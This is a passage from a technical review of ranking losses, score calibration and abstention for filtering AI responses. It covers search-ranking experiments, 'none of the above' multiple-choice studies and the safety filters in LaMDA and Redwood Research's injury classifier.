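If the labels are independent, the pairwise and sigmoid losses can reach their minimum together. This is useful for reward models, which mostly use the pairwise loss. But it holds only when both losses use the same yes-or-no labels, and a human preference between two responses is a different kind of label.

### A listwise loss that agrees with the sigmoid

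Bai and colleagues removed the conflict by changing the listwise loss. They applied the softmax to ln σ(sᵢ) instead of sᵢ. Because exp(ln σ(sᵢ)) = σ(sᵢ), the new loss is

L(compatible) = −(1/Σⱼ yⱼ) · Σᵢ yᵢ ln [σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ)]

A cross-entropy of this form is smallest when the predicted shares equal the true ones:

σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ) = Pᵢ / Σⱼ Pⱼ

The sigmoid loss is smallest when σ(sᵢ) = Pᵢ for every document, and scores that meet this condition also satisfy the earlier equation. In the example, predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 give shares of 2/3 and 1/3, as required. Bai and colleagues add the new loss to the sigmoid loss and call the result "regression-compatible ranking."

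The new listwise loss has no absolute scale, since predictions of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same shares as 0.8 and 0.4. The sigmoid loss is the only part of the sum that distinguishes these two pairs, and the only part that provides a training signal when every candidate in a set is unsafe.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on Web30K, Istella and a Yahoo dataset of 29,921 queries. The method had the best nDCG on all three and a lower calibration error than the ordinary weighted sum: 0.128 against 0.151 on Web30K, 0.155 against 0.185 on Yahoo and 0.024 against 0.027 on Istella. Without the sigmoid part, the log loss on Web30K rose from 0.60 to 1.17. The pointwise model still had a slightly lower calibration error on Web30K, 0.122. The calibration comparison favoured the pointwise model because the researchers chose its settings by log loss and the combined models' settings by nDCG.

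Even when two losses share a minimum, a real model may never reach it, so some trade-off can remain. On data from YouTube's search engine, both combined losses improved nDCG over the pointwise model, the ordinary sum by 0.15% and the compatible version by 0.13%. The ordinary sum made click predictions worse on both accuracy measures, while the compatible version improved one by 0.22% and worsened the other by 0.03%. In a live test with millions of users, the compatible version raised the share of searches leading to clicks by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

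In the YouTube tests, the listwise part had a weight of only 0.001. *MLPlatt* (2026) likewise notes that the method generally keeps most of the weight on the pointwise loss to preserve calibration, and that the gain in nDCG is marginal. Some developers still use the ordinary sum, as *OneRank* (2026) does for a recommendation system.

### Why a reference item may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on video searches at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They trained each model on five days of data, with 1.88 billion examples and about nine videos per search, and tested it on the sixth day. The middle column of the table is the average prediction divided by the observed rate, so 1 is ideal.

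| | nDCG@10 | Predicted ÷ observed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.7269 | 1.02 | 0.0047 |
| RankNet (pairwise) | 0.7297 | 7.83 | 0.5438 |
| ListNet (softmax) | 0.7303 | 8.13 | 0.5975 |
| Weighted sum | 0.7282 | 1.03 | 0.0065 |
| Two outputs | 0.7276 | 1.02 | 0.0052 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.7302 | 1.15 | 0.0126 |
| Regression-compatible | 0.7298 | 0.99 | 0.0044 |
| Self-boosted | 0.7315 | 1.01 | 0.0045 |

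The pointwise model was the worst at ranking, but it was the best calibrated of the models trained with a single loss. RankNet and ListNet predicted positive outcomes at about eight times the observed rate. The calibrated softmax ranked almost as well as ListNet and was much better calibrated, but it still predicted 15% too many positive outcomes. Its ECE was about twice that of the weighted sum or the two-output model.

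One likely reason is that the reference item has only a weak hold on the scores. The proof by Yan and colleagues that shifting the scores raises the loss also gives the size of the increase. If Y is the sum of the labels for a query, then adding a small number w to every score at the minimum raises the loss by about

½ · w² · y₀Y / (y₀ + Y)

When y₀ is small, this is roughly ½y₀w², however many documents there are. Yan and colleagues plot values of y₀ from 0.005 to 0.02 for Web30K. With y₀ = 0.01 and ten relevant documents, adding 1 to every score multiplies every predicted label by 2.7 but raises the loss by only 0.004. Under the sigmoid loss, adding 1 to the score of a single document with a true probability of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.12.

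Sets with no acceptable candidate have just as little influence. Suppose four responses are all unsafe and the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being safe. The sigmoid loss has a gradient of 0.5 on each score, or 2 in total. For the calibrated softmax, the gradients add up to at most y₀, which is 0.01 here. The model therefore learns very little from the sets on which a filter most needs to abstain. Raising y₀ gives these sets more influence, but Yan and colleagues found that calibration improves only up to a point, then gets worse.

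Converting scores to probabilities may also cause error. Minimizing the calibrated softmax loss makes the expected label y₀ exp(sᵢ), which can exceed 1 for a high score. Kuaishou's system normally uses the sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities. If the researchers also used it with the calibrated softmax, the mismatch between the sigmoid and y₀ exp(sᵢ) could explain part of that loss's error.

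Yu, Cohen and colleagues (*Explain then Rank*, 2024) got worse results when they applied the calibrated softmax to BERT, a language model that reads the text of the query and document. On passages from TREC's Deep Learning track, nDCG@10 fell from 0.494 for an existing ranker to 0.422 after further training with this loss. Calibration error fell from 0.320 to 0.221, but Platt scaling reduced it to 0.125 without changing the ranking. They had only 97 training queries and had to leave out most of the irrelevant passages to save memory, so the loss itself may not be the cause.

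The loss in *Improving Calibration in Deep Metric Learning With Cross-Example Softmax* (2020) pushes the score of each correct match above the scores of incorrect matches for all queries in the batch, without using a reference item. Like comparisons between responses to different prompts, this gives a shared order but no cut-off.

### The self-boosted method

The self-boosted method had the best ranking performance at Kuaishou and almost the lowest calibration error. Ranking losses need all the candidates for one search in the same training batch, so developers can't shuffle individual examples to help prevent overfitting. The self-boosted method avoids this constraint by using saved scores. Kuaishou saves the score that the live model gave to every candidate in a search, and the new loss compares one candidate's current score with the other candidates' saved scores, so each example can enter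 training separately.

A second network converts the ranking model's output into a probability, using a non-decreasing function made of 100 straight segments. The function's shape depends on the user and the search but not on the candidate, so it can correct a shift that affects a whole search, like the c(x) that comparisons leave undetermined, without changing the order of the results. The calibration loss trains only this second network, so the loss does not interfere with the ranking.

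The second network's extra flexibility reduced ECE only slightly compared with Platt scaling. For the self-boosted ranker, ECE was 0.0056 without correction, 0.0051 with Platt scaling and 0.0045 with the second network. For ListNet, it was 0.5975 without correction, 0.0073 with Platt scaling and 0.0065 with the second network.

### How calibration error can mislead

The calibration errors from Google and Kuaishou are not comparable, because the researchers grouped the predictions differently. Yan et al. and Bai et al. used ten bins within each query, which puts about 12 documents in each bin on Web30K. With so few documents, chance alone causes a large error. If each of 12 documents has a 50% chance of being relevant and the model correctly predicts 0.5 for all of them, the average gap between the prediction and the fraction that are relevant is still 0.11. Much of the 0.11 to 0.16 that both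 teams report for calibrated models on Web30K could therefore be noise.

Zhang and colleagues pooled predictions from all searches, which nearly eliminates the noise but lets errors on different searches cancel. Suppose a filter assigns a 0.7 probability of being safe to every response to two equally common kinds of prompt. Responses to the first kind are always safe, and responses to the second are safe only 40% of the time. The pooled error is zero because 70% of all the responses are safe, but with a threshold of 0.65 the filter would release every response to the second kind of prompt, 60% of which are unsafe.

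A model can also have a perfect ECE without distinguishing between candidates. If 90% of responses are safe, a filter that gives every response a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on average, but it must either release everything or reject everything. Yu and colleagues saw a milder version on the TREC passages, 58% of which had the lowest grade. A model whose predictions were bunched near that grade had an ECE of 0.123, lower than the 0.134 of a model whose predictions covered more of the scale.

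Their alternative computes the error separately for documents of each true grade, then averages the results. The model that used more of the scale did better on this measure. But the measure also penalises justified uncertainty. If a passage is equally likely to be grade 0 or grade 2, the correct expected grade is 1, and the measure counts an error of 1 whichever grade turns out to be right. The score therefore depends on both how well a model distinguishes documents and how well calibrated it is.

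### Calibration after training

Developers can also leave the ranking model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. Platt scaling replaces a score s with σ(as + b), where a and b are fitted to labelled examples. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that best fits the labels. Both apply the same function to every candidate, so two candidates with the same score get the same probability. If a score of −3 belongs to a safe response for one prompt and an unsafe response for another, neither method can distinguish them.

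*Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the calibration function depend on the candidate's features. A neural network predicts the function's slope, which is always positive, and integrates it to get the function. Among candidates with the same features, a higher original score therefore always gives a higher probability, but candidates with different features can change order. Training combines the sigmoid loss with the squared gap between the average prediction and the average label in each bin. The researchers point out that closing this gap is necessary but not sufficient for ideal calibration, in which every prediction equals the candidate's own probability.

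They tested the method on Avazu, a public dataset of about 40 million ad showings. ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.009 with isotonic regression and to 0.003 with the new method. The relative error for individual websites was much larger, falling from 0.42 to 0.23 with isotonic regression and to 0.12 with the new method. Isotonic regression therefore removed almost four-fifths of the overall error but less than half of the error at website level. The equivalent check for a safety filter would measure calibration separately for different types of prompt, such as medical, legal and coding.

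Most of the improvement came from the features. Without them, the new method had an ECE of 0.008 and a website-level error of 0.21, close to isotonic regression. Fitting the function took 8.1 million labelled examples, which are easy to collect from clicks but hardly possible to collect as expert safety labels. With a few thousand labels, Platt scaling or isotonic regression would probably be a safer choice.

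Large systems still commonly correct scores after training. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a calibration layer that uses a language model's raw scores and other information about the search to estimate a separate probability for each of 25 positions on the page, since people click more on results near the top.

### Graded labels

A yes-or-no label does not record how bad an unacceptable candidate is. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter*, wanted to predict each document's grade as well as its rank, partly so that a search engine could filter out poor documents. One of their models has a separate output f for each grade boundary l:

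P(y ≥ l) = σ(f(l))

It ranks documents by expected grade, which is the sum of these probabilities over all the boundaries above 0.

A filter that requires a minimum grade should set its threshold on the probability that a response reaches that grade, not on the expected grade. Suppose a response must have at least grade 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the threshold applies to P(y ≥ 2). A response that is certain to be grade 2 has an expected grade of 2, and so does one with a two-thirds chance of grade 3 and a one-third chance of grade 0, but the second has a one-third chance of failing the standard.

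The best results on Web30K came from combining a ranking loss with a loss that treats each grade as a separate class. This model predicted 60.3% of grades correctly and had an nDCG@10 of 0.511. A model trained only to rank, with grade boundaries fitted to its scores afterward, got 57.1% and 0.506. The gap in accuracy was much larger on the Yahoo data, 52.3% against 29.9%. Combining the ranking loss with a squared-error loss, which treats grades as ordinary numbers, predicted only 54.6% of grades correctly on Web30K.

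Accuracy means little on Istella because 96.3% of documents have grade 0, so always predicting 0 would be slightly more accurate than any of the nine methods tested. Accuracy would also mean little on a safety dataset in which serious failures are rare.

### From calibrated scores to abstention

A threshold on any of these calibrated scores would let a system return nothing when every candidate scores below it. But the ranking experiments measured only the order of the candidates and the accuracy of the predictions, so they do not show how often such a system would abstain correctly.

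Better calibration does not necessarily improve the choice of which cases to reject. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number, on shopping searches. Expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.013. The paper also averaged the error rate as the system abstained on more and more of its least confident decisions, and this average stayed at 0.385. A method that changed which decisions counted as most confident reduced it to 0.331. Calibration helps a developer set the threshold at a chosen level of risk, but the number of good responses rejected at that level depends on how well the scores separate good responses from bad across all prompts.

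Yu and colleagues came closer to testing abstention by examining whether scores could predict how well a search engine had done on each query. They used a standard formula based on the scores of the top ten documents. Its correlation with actual performance was 0.18 for the uncalibrated ranker, about zero for the calibrated softmax, and 0.27 for a model that instead took as input a language model's arguments for and against each passage's relevance. These figures are uncertain because there were only 67 test queries, but they provide no evidence that the calibrated softmax made it easier to recognise a query with poor results.

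Choosing the top candidate can also make a score miscalibrated, even if the score is calibrated across all candidates. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, and each easy prompt has four responses that score 0.9, of which 96% are safe. The other half are hard, and each hard prompt has three responses that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9, which is safe only 66% of the time. The share of all 0.9-scoring responses that are safe is (4 × 0.96 + 0.66)/5 = 0.9, so the score looks calibrated. But a filter returns only the top response to each prompt, and the share of those that are safe is (0.96 + 0.66)/2 = 0.81. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) calls this selection-induced miscalibration. A developer should therefore check the threshold on top-ranked responses alone, since the filter can release no others.

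## Search rerankers and multiple-choice tests with a "none of these" answer

A threshold on the top score uses only one score from the list. The other scores may also help show whether the list contains anything good, and a system can use all of them to decide when to return nothing.

Search engines often work in two stages. A fast retriever finds candidate documents, then a slower, more accurate model called a reranker scores each one against the query and sorts them. Developers often use a reranker through an online service that returns only the scores, so they cannot retrain or inspect it. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues, 2024) presents an abstention method for this situation. It turns the scores into a single confidence value, and the system shows the ranking only if that value is above a threshold.

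### Confidence from a list of scores

Three of their confidence functions need no labelled data: the highest score, the standard deviation of the scores, and the gap between the top two. Another is a linear rule:

u = β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + βₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the lowest score in the list and sₖ is the highest. To fit the rule, the researchers took queries with known relevant documents and measured how well the reranker had ordered each list, mainly by average precision, which is high when the relevant documents come first. They then chose the coefficients β that best predicted the quality of the ordering from the scores.

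The standard deviation and the gap are both shift-invariant, so neither can distinguish prompt A from prompt B in the earlier example. Each of B's scores is 5 lower than its counterpart for A, but both lists have a standard deviation of 1.1 and a gap of 1. A small spread may mean that every candidate is good or that every candidate is bad. The highest score does distinguish A from B. Under the linear rule, adding c to every score changes the confidence by c(β₁ + … + βₖ), so the rule responds to the overall level of the scores unless these coefficients add up to zero.

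The researchers tested 22 rerankers on six datasets in English, French and Chinese, with ten candidates per query. They fitted the rule on 80% of the queries and tested it on the rest. As they raised the threshold, they recorded the average ranking quality for the queries that the system still answered. They summarised each method by the area under the curve of quality against abstention rate, rescaled as follows:

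normalised area = (area − area for random abstention) / (area for an oracle − area for random abstention)

Random abstention scores 0%. The oracle, which knows the labels and always rejects the worst rankings first, scores 100%.

| Confidence function | Average of six datasets | SciDocs | StackOverflow | mMARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 27.5% | 49.2% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| Standard deviation | 28.5% | 58.7% | 24.6% | 31.0% |
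| Gap between top two | 21.5% | 4.7% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| Fitted linear rule | 37.4% | 65.4% | 42.6% | 34.0% |

Every method beat random abstention on average, and the fitted rule was the best overall. On SciDocs, the score gap between the top two candidates was nearly useless, probably because about five of the ten candidates are relevant, so the top two are usually both good.

The fitted rule needs few labels but transfers poorly. With one reranker, it outperformed the standard deviation after 9 to 80 labelled queries, depending on the dataset. When the researchers fitted it on one dataset and tested it on the others, its average fell to 27.8%, below the 30.4% for the standard deviation. The rule fitted on SciDocs scored only 11.6%. The best coefficients depend on how many candidates are usually relevant, and most of the other datasets have only one or two relevant candidates per query.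 A rule fitted on prompts with several safe responses might fail in the same way on prompts with no safe responses.

Every query in these tests had at least one relevant document, so the tests do not show whether the method can detect a list with none. Average precision and nDCG are both undefined for such a list. To build a filter that detects these lists, a developer would have to include them in the labelled data and fit the rule to a different target, such as whether any candidate is acceptable.

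### Rerankers that write out an order

Many rerankers built on language models return a ranking without scores. In listwise reranking, the model reads the query and a numbered list of passages, then writes the numbers in order of relevance, such as 3, 1, 2. The model could give the same order for three excellent passages or three useless ones, so there is no score to compare with a threshold. Long lists also don't fit into one prompt, so the system reranks overlapping groups one after another, and the model never compares all the passages together.

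Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, replaced the written order with numerical scores. Their 7-billion-parameter model computes two scores for each passage. The list-view score takes the other passages in the group into account. The point-view score depends only on the query and the passage, because the model encodes each passage separately.

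Both scores learn from orderings written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a pairwise loss. With this loss alone, the list-view scores for each group can have their own shift, so a score of 4 in one group may mean less than a 3 in another. The researchers therefore added a calibration loss. Let ℓᵢ and pᵢ be the list-view and point-view scores of passage i. For every pair with pᵢ > pⱼ, the loss adds

−ln σ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)

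which is small when the list-view scores put the two passages in the same order as the point-view scores. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, apparently by mistake.) The pairs include passages for different queries in the same training batch.

The calibration improved ranking a lot. On ten datasets from the BEIR search benchmark, the full method had an average nDCG@10 of 56.8, compared with 52.9 without the cross-query pairs and 52.1 without any calibration loss. Using the point-view scores alone gave 55.3, so giving the model the other passages helped too.

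Every loss here is pairwise, so the scores still have no fixed zero. Comparisons between queries are also less reliable than they look, because the point-view scores are trained only on orderings within a query. Those orderings leave the shift c(x) undetermined, and the calibration loss passes it on to the list-view scores. The shift doesn't matter when the system merges several groups for one query, because all the passages share it. But a single threshold for all queries, which Ren and colleagues did not test, could give wrong results.

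### Searches where no passage contains the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using passages from a search engine. If none of the passages contains the answer, the model should say so. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced NoMIRACL, a dataset for testing this in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article, then judged whether up to ten retrieved passages were relevant to each question. For some questions, none were. One annotator asked what the AC button on a calculator stands for, and the search found Wikipedia's article on calculators, which does not explain it.

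The researchers prompted each model to answer either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". They measured two error rates: how often a model said yes when no passage was relevant, and how often it said "I don't know" when at least one was. Both are necessary because a model that always says yes never misses a relevant passage. If a model ignores the passages and says yes at a fixed rate, its two error rates add up to 100%.

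Models in the Llama 2 and Orca-2 families answered yes to more than 88% of the questions with no relevant passage. Mistral and Llama 3 models made this error less often but missed relevant passages more often, in up to 74.9% of cases. Of the eleven models, GPT-4 had the best balance between the two errors. The researchers kept only the first 375 tokens of each passage to save space, which may have caused some of the misses. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the prompt asked an absolute question, and these errors show that such wording does not guarantee a reliable absolute judgment.

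### Removing the correct option from a test

A multiple-choice test usually guarantees that one option is correct, so a model can do well by picking whichever looks best. Several research teams have removed this guarantee by replacing the correct option with "none of the above" or a similar phrase, which then becomes the right answer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in every possible order of the options, which rules out most lucky guesses. The questions came from MMLU, a test of 57 school, university and professional subjects, and from Indian medical entrance exams. The model's accuracy on these questions was therefore 100% before the researchers changed the options, so any later errors came from the change.

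*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which covered 28 models on MMLU. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Their average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it was the correct answer. Students also did worse in a study the paper cites, where the average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the answer.

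*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested 16 models on MMLU and on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had a clinician check each altered question. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) combined three sets of medical questions. The table gives selected results.

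| Study | Questions | Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy when "none" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MMLU, selected | GPT-4o | 100% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | MMLU, selected | Llama 3 70B | 100% | 23% |
| Tam and colleagues | MMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% |
| Tam and colleagues | MMLU | Claude 3 Haiku | 80% | 21% |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Unpublished exam, in English | o3-mini | 92% | 77% |
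| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Unpublished exam, in English | GPT-4o | 85% | 69% |
| Bedi and colleagues | MedQA, checked | DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| Bedi and colleagues | MedQA, checked | Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Three medical sets | GPT-5-mini | 91% | 64% |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Three medical sets | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 55% |

In the study by Bedi and colleagues, o3-mini fell from 96% to 79%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 68 questions, but even the smallest drop was statistically significant.

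Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the questions themselves. Bedi and colleagues altered 100 questions, and the clinician confirmed "none of the other answers" as correct for only 68. Many exam questions are relative, meaning that they ask for the best of the listed options. One in *ReMedQA* asks for "the most direct necessary component" of a heart cell's relaxation, and if the best option is removed, a test-taker can reasonably choose the next most direct. The other studies relied mainly on automatic filtering to remove unsuitable questions. If a third of the altered questions in *ReMedQA* still have a defensible second choice, a score of 64% could be close to the best possible. The checked MedQA questions are better evidence, and Llama 3.3 70B still lost nearly half of its accuracy on them.

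### Why models choose a wrong option

One possible explanation for the remaining errors is relative choice, in which the model picks the most plausible option without checking whether it is correct. Another is memorisation, in which the model recognises the correct answer from its training data and fails when that answer is removed. Models may also have learned from real exams that "none of the above" is seldom correct, so they avoid it.

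Memorisation seems to explain only a small part of the loss in accuracy. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU, on average, and 50% on the exam that had never been public. The average loss on MMLU was 57% in the original English and 58% in Spanish, and the losses on the Spanish exam were almost equal in the two languages. These averages slightly contradict the paper's argument that models lose more on questions in the original language, which are more likely to be in the training data, than on translations.

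*ReMedQA* provides a more direct test because it also asked each question without any options. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B answered 83% to 86% of these open questions correctly, 20 to 29 percentage points above their accuracy when "none" was the right choice. A model that can produce an answer without options does not depend on seeing it in the list, whether or not it memorised the answer. Language models graded the open answers, so generous grading may account for some of the gap.

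A model that merely lost its memorised answer would have to guess, and would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. In the study by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 9% of the altered MMLU questions right. They take such results as a sign that models have learned to avoid "none". But a model that always picks the most plausible specific answer would never choose "none" either, so relative choice would explain a score below chance just as well.

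Researchers can separate the two by removing the "none" option. Wang and colleagues did this by showing models each option alone and asking whether it was correct. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but also 27% of the wrong ones on MMLU questions that it had answered correctly in every order of the options. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% and 58%. Avoidance of "none" cannot explain these errors. The errors suggest, as Wang and colleagues propose, that the models regard several options as acceptable and choose the best. A general tendency to say yes could also contribute.

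These error rates matter for a filter that judges each response separately, because its chance of releasing an unacceptable candidate that it scored as acceptable (a false acceptance) grows with the number of candidates. If GPT-4o judged three wrong options independently, it would accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. When it saw the three together with "none of the above", it made an error on only 40% of the questions. Errors on the same question are probably correlated, so the true figure for separate judgments may be lower than 61%, but judging candidates one at a time does not by itself prevent false acceptances.

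In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told the models that they could reply "no answer". With example questions in the prompt, GPT-4o replied "no answer" to only about 60% of the questions. Its accuracy with "none of the above" on MMLU had been 69% with examples and 60% without them. With examples, GPT-4o mini replied "no answer" to 33% of the questions, while its accuracy with "none of the above" had been 51%. Both models therefore rejected all the specific answers more often when "none of the above" was in the list.

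Other results show that models do avoid "none". Cocchieri and colleagues also gave models the options without the question. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini chose "none of the provided options" 3.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 14.5%. The models had no basis for rejecting the other options, but random choice would have given 25%. Wording matters too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 300 grade-school maths problems in which the last of five options was always correct. The model chose that option 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 17% when it was worded "Something else". Relative choice among the specific answers would not predict this difference, since those answers stayed the same.

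Models do not always avoid "none of the above", though. In the study by Tam and colleagues, average accuracy fell by six points when it replaced a wrong option. A model that never chose it would have had one fewer wrong answer to choose from, so some models must have chosen it wrongly.

Tam and colleagues also tested the effect of training data by training Llama 3 8B on ordinary questions and on questions with "none" as either the right or a wrong answer. The best version used direct preference optimization on pairs of right and wrong answers.

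| Llama 3 8B on MMLU | Trained without "none" | Trained with "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None" is correct | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |

Training raised accuracy on GPQA, a harder science test that was not part of the training, from 18% to 39% when "none" was correct and lowered it from 39% to 30% when "none" was wrong. The gain shows that training data matter, but the loss means the training partly just made the model more willing to choose "none." Because the gain was larger than the loss, the model may also have become better at telling the two cases apart.

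Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often "none" is the right answer. If it is right for a share q of questions, the retrained model is more accurate on MMLU when

0.577q + 0.547(1 − q) > 0.285q + 0.641(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 24%. On ordinary exams, where "none" is seldom right, the retraining would lower the score. A safety filter might prefer the retrained model even at a lower q, because releasing an unsafe response usually costs more than withholding a safe one.

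Models seem to do better when they can work out an answer before looking at the options. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than a fifth in college mathematics but by about half or more in business ethics. They suggest that a model calculates the answer to a maths problem and then checks whether it is listed, whereas in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. However, GPT-3.5 did poorly on the grade-school problems, so a question that can be answered by calculation doesn't guarantee a good result. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The three large models in *ReMedQA* can also reason before answering, but the researchers kept their reasoning effort low or medium to save money, so the scores may understate their ability.

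## LaMDA and an injury classifier: filtering by threshold before ranking

On a multiple-choice question with a "none" option, a model has to compare the options and decide whether any is correct, all in one answer. A filter can make these two judgments separately. Two systems from 2022 did this by first testing each response against a safety threshold. Their models are small and weak by current standards, but the design is still in use.

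### LaMDA

LaMDA was a family of chatbot models at Google, the largest with 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how it chose a reply. The model wrote several candidates and gave each a safety score. The system removed every candidate whose score fell below a threshold, then returned the remaining one with the highest value of

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

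Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that human raters would say yes. A sensible response makes sense in the conversation, a specific one would not fit just any conversation, and an interesting one is likely to catch someone's attention. The triple weight on sensibleness worked well for all the measures. Safety is not in the formula, so a response that easily passed the threshold had no advantage over one that barely passed.

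In the paper, the model before fine-tuning chose among 16 candidates by likelihood and length. The paper gives no number for the finished system, and Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) mention only "several" candidates for it in *LaMDA*, a Google blog post.

LaMDA both wrote and scored the responses. To score a response, it processed the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and computed the probability that the next token would be the desired rating. It had already processed the conversation and the response, so each score took only a few extra tokens.

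The safety scores came from absolute labels. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totalling about 48,000 turns. Some conversations were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics, and some were attempts to provoke unsafe replies. Three other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply violated each of a list of safety objectives, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective. About 86% of the replies passed. Nobody compared one reply with another, so a conversation in which every reply was unsafe produced only unsafe labels.

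On 1,458 held-out turns from the provocative conversations, the share of safe responses rose from 88.0% for the original 137-billion-parameter model to 94.6% with safety and quality fine-tuning. The complete system, which could also look up facts, reached 95.2%, but the 0.6-point difference is within sampling error. Size mattered much less than fine-tuning. With only 2 billion parameters, the complete system still reached 93.8%, well above the largest model without fine-tuning.

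Google also used the safety and quality scores to select 800,000 of 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, then trained the model to imitate them. This training probably made the candidates themselves safer and so contributed to this gain. The paper does not report the effect of the filter alone.

About 5% of the final responses were still unsafe. If each candidate were unsafe 12% of the time, independently of the others, all four candidates would be unsafe in only 0.02% of cases. So either the classifier often passed unsafe candidates, or some prompts produced almost only unsafe ones.

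Thoppilan and colleagues don't give the threshold's value or say what the system does when no candidate reaches it. A developer who copied the design could return a stock refusal, sample again or release the candidate with the highest safety score. Releasing that candidate would be least-bad selection, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a similar procedure for the Gemini chatbot, in which the model drafts several versions of a response, each draft undergoes a safety check, and the system ranks the remaining drafts by quality. It does not describe a fallback either.

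### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how rare a filter could make one narrow kind of failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system to continue fan-fiction stories without injuring anyone. A generator with 2.7 billion parameters read three sentences and wrote a fourth, which a classifier with 304 million parameters scored for injury. The system did not rank sentences but released the first one that scored below the threshold. If a sentence failed, the system tried again, up to 100 times, and output nothing if none passed.

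Under the labellers' written definition, a sentence was injurious if it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted too. During training, the researchers treated sentences labelled "unsure" as injurious.

They made the threshold as strict as they could without noticeably harming the stories. They did not base it on how bad an injury would be, whereas the TREC organisers derived theirs from a utility measure. Contractors compared pairs of sentences from the unfiltered generator, and from these comparisons the researchers estimated how filtered output would do at each threshold. They chose the strictest one at which filtered output would still win at least 48% of comparisons with unfiltered output, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Ties counted as half a win, so 50%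 would mean no loss of quality.

The system therefore used an absolute judgment for injury and a relative one for quality. Ziegler and colleagues preferred comparisons for quality because earlier work had found absolute scores hard to calibrate across raters.

The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so a sentence passed only if its injury score was below about 0.2%. The score was not a calibrated probability, partly because the researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times in the training data. If it had been, these thresholds would imply that an injury is about 500 times as bad as a harmless sentence is good.

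Without the filter, 2.4% of 100,033 test sentences were injurious. The table shows results for the first classifier and three later versions, each trained on one more set of adversarial examples than the version before.

| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Failure rate after filtering | Harmless sentences rejected | Quality (50% = no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 0.0017 | 2 | 0.0030% | 25.5% | 49.3% |
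| + handwritten attacks | 0.0021 | 3 | 0.0049% | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| + paraphrased attacks | 0.0017 | 2 | 0.0034% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| + attacks written with a tool | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.0022% | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The filter reduced the failure rate from 2.4% to between 0.002% and 0.005%, and raters barely noticed a difference in quality. The reduced rates are uncertain because each is based on only two or three missed injuries. For the final classifier, the 95% interval is 0 to 0.0056%, and the researchers warn that this is probably too narrow. The missed injuries were mostly implied, as when one character tells another, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you."

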